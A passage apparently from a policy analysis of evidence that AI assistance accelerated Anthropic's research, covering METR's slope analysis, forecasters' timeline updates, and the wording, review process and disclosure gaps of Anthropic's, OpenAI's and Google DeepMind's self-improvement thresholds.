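METR's main analysis has a single change of slope in October 2025. dprkay thinks it is more likely that there was a substantial jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a more moderate acceleration, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay agrees with METR that the later internal models are too good for a jump alone to explain.

The steeper slope in this fit is hard to attribute to Mythos itself, because the slope changes as soon as Mythos becomes available inside Anthropic, which leaves no time for adoption and training. An earlier assistant, Claude Opus 4.5, would have to be the cause. To allow for the delay, dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which raised the factor to 1.69.

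If scores jumped and then rose at 1.63 times the old pace, they would be rising about 24 points a year, compared with 29 in the single-bend version. If both lines pass through the latest scores, they will be only about five points apart after a year, which is not much more than the error on one model's score. Scores from more models would help distinguish the two, but for now the choice depends mostly on whether one thinks something special happened with Mythos.

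METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle whether a larger training run caused the jump. dprkay first thought it ruled this out, then realized that it might mean only that compute had not begun to grow faster. One large run that is on the long-term trend could raise a model's score a lot without any change in the growth rate of compute.

If better methods alone made Mythos Preview so good, Anthropic would have had to train the much weaker Opus 4.7 with far less compute than its trend implied. This is possible, but a jump in size seems at least as natural an explanation.

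dprkay also raises a problem that affects every version of the chart. People write new benchmarks in response to better models, and developers train models in response to new benchmarks, which may push combined scores towards straight lines whatever the underlying research is doing. The error bars are also large enough that the apparent bend could be partly noise.

### What forecasters did with the result

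METR's finding surprised many people who follow AI research closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most visibly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's expectations had hardly changed. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts sharply forward and named METR's assessment as the biggest reason.

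They estimated that METR's figures imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly this number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), as does taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. In August, even the most aggressive distribution from their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. The estimated speedup was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid progress.

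The forecasts concern what the group calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. After the assessment, everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

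Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get there:

| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
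| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

For the last method, they used their existing forecasting model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In most of these, AI improves very quickly. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later, because that implied slower growth than in most of the remaining futures.

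This filter treats 1.7 as if it were a measurement. If METR would not be surprised by an overall factor of 1.3 or 3, and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the effect of AI could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5. Greenblatt had expected the bottom of that range before the assessment. Under the group's own model, 1.7 was very unlikely, so the lower part of the range deserves more weight than the filter gives it. Lifland and colleagues did not rely on this method alone, and they describe their attempts to explain why the model was wrong as highly preliminary.

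Some forecasts depend much less on what caused the acceleration. If models keep improving at the recent pace, the straight-line method gives a date in 2027 whether that pace comes from AI assistance or reinforcement learning. Davidson similarly treats faster progress from a higher starting point as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. A doubling driven by AI would rule out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments already prevents faster research, though chips could still become a limit later.

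Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's role should not ignore the acceleration. If researchers were not getting much more done, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, which would also strengthen later feedback from automated research. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore undermines the February 2027 forecast, which assumes that AI caused the acceleration, but gives little reason to return to the forecasts from August.

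## Rates of progress as thresholds and reporting requirements

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so the difference between a 1.9-fold and a 2.1-fold acceleration may matter a lot to Anthropic, though it matters little to a forecaster.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on July 8 includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second route has four conditions:

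- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The pace is also at least twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, sustained over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
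- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy gives doubling the pace of progress as an example. If training compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling that pace means 81-fold growth a year. If training compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold a year, which is three times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. With equal weights for labour and experiment compute, this would require a researcher uplift of about 9.

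The February version of the policy was less clear. It described AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April could mean doubling either the pace of capabilities progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant the first. If it had meant the second, the median answer of 4 in its March staff poll would already have been twice the threshold.

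### How the wording decides the result

The first two conditions sound alike, but a developer can meet one without the other. Here are three imaginary developers, with progress in benchmark points per year:

| | Fastest earlier pace | Pace now without AI | Pace now with AI | Compared with earlier | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas have become harder to find | 15 | 10 | 20 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
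| A new training method has helped | 15 | 20 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Only AI assistance has changed | 15 | 15 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the third developer meets both conditions. Anthropic revised the policy in July partly to exclude cases like the first. It reasoned that if other causes keep slowing progress while AI speeds it up, the overall pace may never rise sharply. That reasoning suits a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement. But half of the first developer's progress would already come from AI, which seems worth reporting even if its benchmark chart looks ordinary.

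The threshold also depends on which period is used as the baseline. Epoch AI estimated that the field gained 8.3 points a year on its index before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. If the first figure is typical of 2018 to 2024, the February baseline would have put the threshold at 16.6 points. The whole field would almost have reached it in 2025, probably because of reasoning models. A more recent baseline avoids this problem, but it may include some AI assistance. METR's baseline for Anthropic, about 15 points a year on the company's own index, runs until October 2025. If AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.1 during that period, the pace without AI would have been about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic's recent 29 points a year would then be 2.1 times that pace, compared with 1.9 times the unadjusted baseline.

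The policy doesn't name a measure of overall capabilities either. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but adding other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic's pretraining loss, crudely measured, has been falling slightly more than twice as fast as before. A company that can choose among these measures after seeing the results can choose whether it falls above or below the threshold.

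The policy also does not specify how certain Anthropic has to be. METR's 95% interval around 1.9 ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which implies roughly a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2, counting only the errors that the interval covers. A company going by its best estimate would conclude that it had not met the threshold, but one that had to rule out a doubling could not do so. Waiting for near certainty would take far too long, because in the earlier example of five models released over a year, the estimated factor would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval was above 2.

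The third condition is easy to meet because a substantial AI contribution need only be "plausible". METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration clearly satisfies it, and Tadepalli's alternative figure of 44% probably would too. Someone who attributes the acceleration to the late arrival of reinforcement learning would have to show that a substantial AI contribution was implausible, which is much harder than offering another explanation. However, the same policy also describes the threshold more strictly, as an acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation. When the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's, whether the threshold is met could depend on which word is applied.

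### From "not yet" to "imminently"

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in late February 2026, its threshold was AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. The company already found this hard to rule out, and wrote that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. METR then reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. It also criticized the company for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of automated research supported that conclusion.

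By the August report, partial acceleration had become the main question. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarizes the public version's claim that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The confidential version was less definite and gave a central estimate just under 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

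Since one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet the public wording implied that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling. METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, even if they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In February, METR had criticized Anthropic for having too little evidence for a conclusion that was probably correct. In August, Anthropic had better evidence, but its public statement left out how close that evidence was to the threshold.

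A public statement that "research" is nearly twice as fast also doesn't tell readers whether a company is near a threshold for how fast capabilities improve. By the earlier arithmetic, doubling the pace of efficiency gains makes capabilities improve only about 1.6 times as fast, because the rest of the improvement comes from larger training runs.

The next public statement came in the filing for Anthropic's share offering. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported on November 2 that Anthropic expected future models might soon reach the threshold for recursive self-improvement (RSI), but said that current ones had not. Cotra quotes the filing as saying that the company "may imminently meet" it. US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, which gives them a reason to be candid that they may not have in a voluntary safety report.

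Four days later, Cotra compared METR's new assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's case is strongest on the third and fourth conditions, since METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. It is weaker on the second, because METR's overall figure of about 2 relies partly on redacted evidence and its baseline was an average over 19 months, whereas the policy requires the fastest sustained pace.

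Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold a day after saying that Mythos 5.2 had not. The words "or expect" in the policy may explain this, because they allow a company to meet the threshold through progress it expects, even if that progress has not yet appeared in a finished model.

### Who checks the company's answer

Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to stop developing models, because the policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a risk report covers models that have crossed the threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

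A weakness of this arrangement is that Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, and outside review is guaranteed only if it decides they have. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. The Trust had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the relevant section anyway as part of its larger assessment, but published the review about twelve weeks after the report.

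For a required review, Anthropic promises in its policy to give the reviewer everything it can legally share. The reviewer must publish an opinion on the redactions and may criticize the company, but may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size, cost or architecture. Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July, it had to show the report to all staff with regular clearance.

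The terms of access and publication have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For the assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR saw far more data but had to withhold most of what it found informative. An evaluator with deeper access can reach a better-informed conclusion but may be able to publish less of its reasoning.

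### What other companies' thresholds would require

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its highest threshold for self-improvement much further away. One way for a model to reach it is to cause a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The framework's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking only four weeks.

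On Anthropic's combined index, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1. Repeating that gain every four weeks would mean about 85 points a year, roughly three times Anthropic's recent pace. A developer could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's. Applying OpenAI's test also requires deciding what counts as an equivalent generation, which is difficult when companies release several models from one pretraining run.

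Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave the example of AI making algorithmic progress three times as fast. If efficiency gains accounted for 56% of earlier progress, this would make overall progress about 2.1 times as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold. The September 2025 version refers instead to progress accelerating substantially from historical rates and gives no number.

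| Framework | Rate that meets the threshold | Baseline | Main quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice as fast | Fastest sustained pace without much AI help, and the pace expected without it | Overall capabilities |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times as fast, for several months | 2024 | Time between equivalent model generations |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Three times as fast (an example) | Not specified | Compute multipliers |
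| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster | Historical rates | Not specified |

All of these also require someone to judge AI's contribution. A company could comply with the last one without calculating an acceleration factor, because "substantially" has no clear threshold.

### The Chan proposal

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies collect such data routinely, whether or not they think they are near a threshold. Of their 14 metrics, compute efficiency comes closest to measuring algorithmic progress. A developer can measure it with a modest number of training runs, but the result doesn't show whether AI assistance caused the improvement.

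Chan and colleagues focus their recommendations on relatively neglected metrics, and compute efficiency is not among their priorities. But several of the priorities would help explain a change in efficiency. They consider it relatively straightforward to track research headcount, how a company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. They recommend using the metrics together because each has different weaknesses.

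They also expect some figures to be too sensitive to publish. Rivals would learn from a compute multiplier that there is a valuable technique to look for, though not what it is. Companies could share such figures only with auditors or selected government officials. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the division of compute and the capital share, and perhaps publish industry totals.

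However, industry totals would be a poor way to detect acceleration. If one of four developers doubled its pace and the others did not change, the average would rise by only 25%. With so few frontier developers, a total might also protect secrets poorly. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A developer could let outsiders check much more without publishing any of its methods:

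| Item | What it would allow outsiders to check | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every major model, including unreleased ones, with the date staff got access | Whether the pace changed, and when | The public |
| Baseline period, index and statistical method, chosen in advance | Whether the company picked a favourable analysis | The public |
| Growth in training compute, experiment compute and research headcount | Whether other inputs explain the change | The public |
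| Compute multipliers, with the reference recipe and how the company tuned it | Whether the research itself improved faster | Auditors; perhaps a summary for the public |
| Exact compute for each model, and where each major advance came from | Whether the attribution to AI is sound | Auditors and government officials |

Growth figures would be enough for most of the public part. A company could report its experiment compute as a multiple of its January 2025 level, such as 1.4 and later 2.1. Outsiders could compare this growth with the growth in capabilities without learning how many chips the company owns. Companies could report the figures Davidson requests for compute multipliers in a similar form.

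A company should decide in advance how it will handle changes to the measure. If it adds benchmarks to its index, for example, it could publish scores from both the old and new versions for at least one period. It should also state in advance what result would cross the threshold, such as a best estimate above 2 or a 25% chance that the true factor exceeds 2. Given METR's interval for Anthropic, only the second rule would have triggered a review.

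Reports also have to be frequent enough to reveal an acceleration early. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its information can be up to 30 days old at publication. If the pace of progress doubled just after one report's cutoff, the public might wait seven months for the next report, and by then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in 14 months. Anthropic promises an update within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but a gradual acceleration may never produce one model that clearly qualifies. For detecting an acceleration, a short quarterly table would be more useful than a long report twice a year.

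### Legal requirements

Two existing laws require AI developers to disclose related information, but neither requires them to report how fast their models are improving. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used for training and share this with regulators on request, but regulators could not calculate an acceleration factor from training compute alone.

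Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems, and whether that case is good enough. Until then, legislators could demand evidence that already exists. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted METR assessment and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. That would let officials examine the redacted reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, but a single subpoena would not give them comparable figures from other developers or from the following year.
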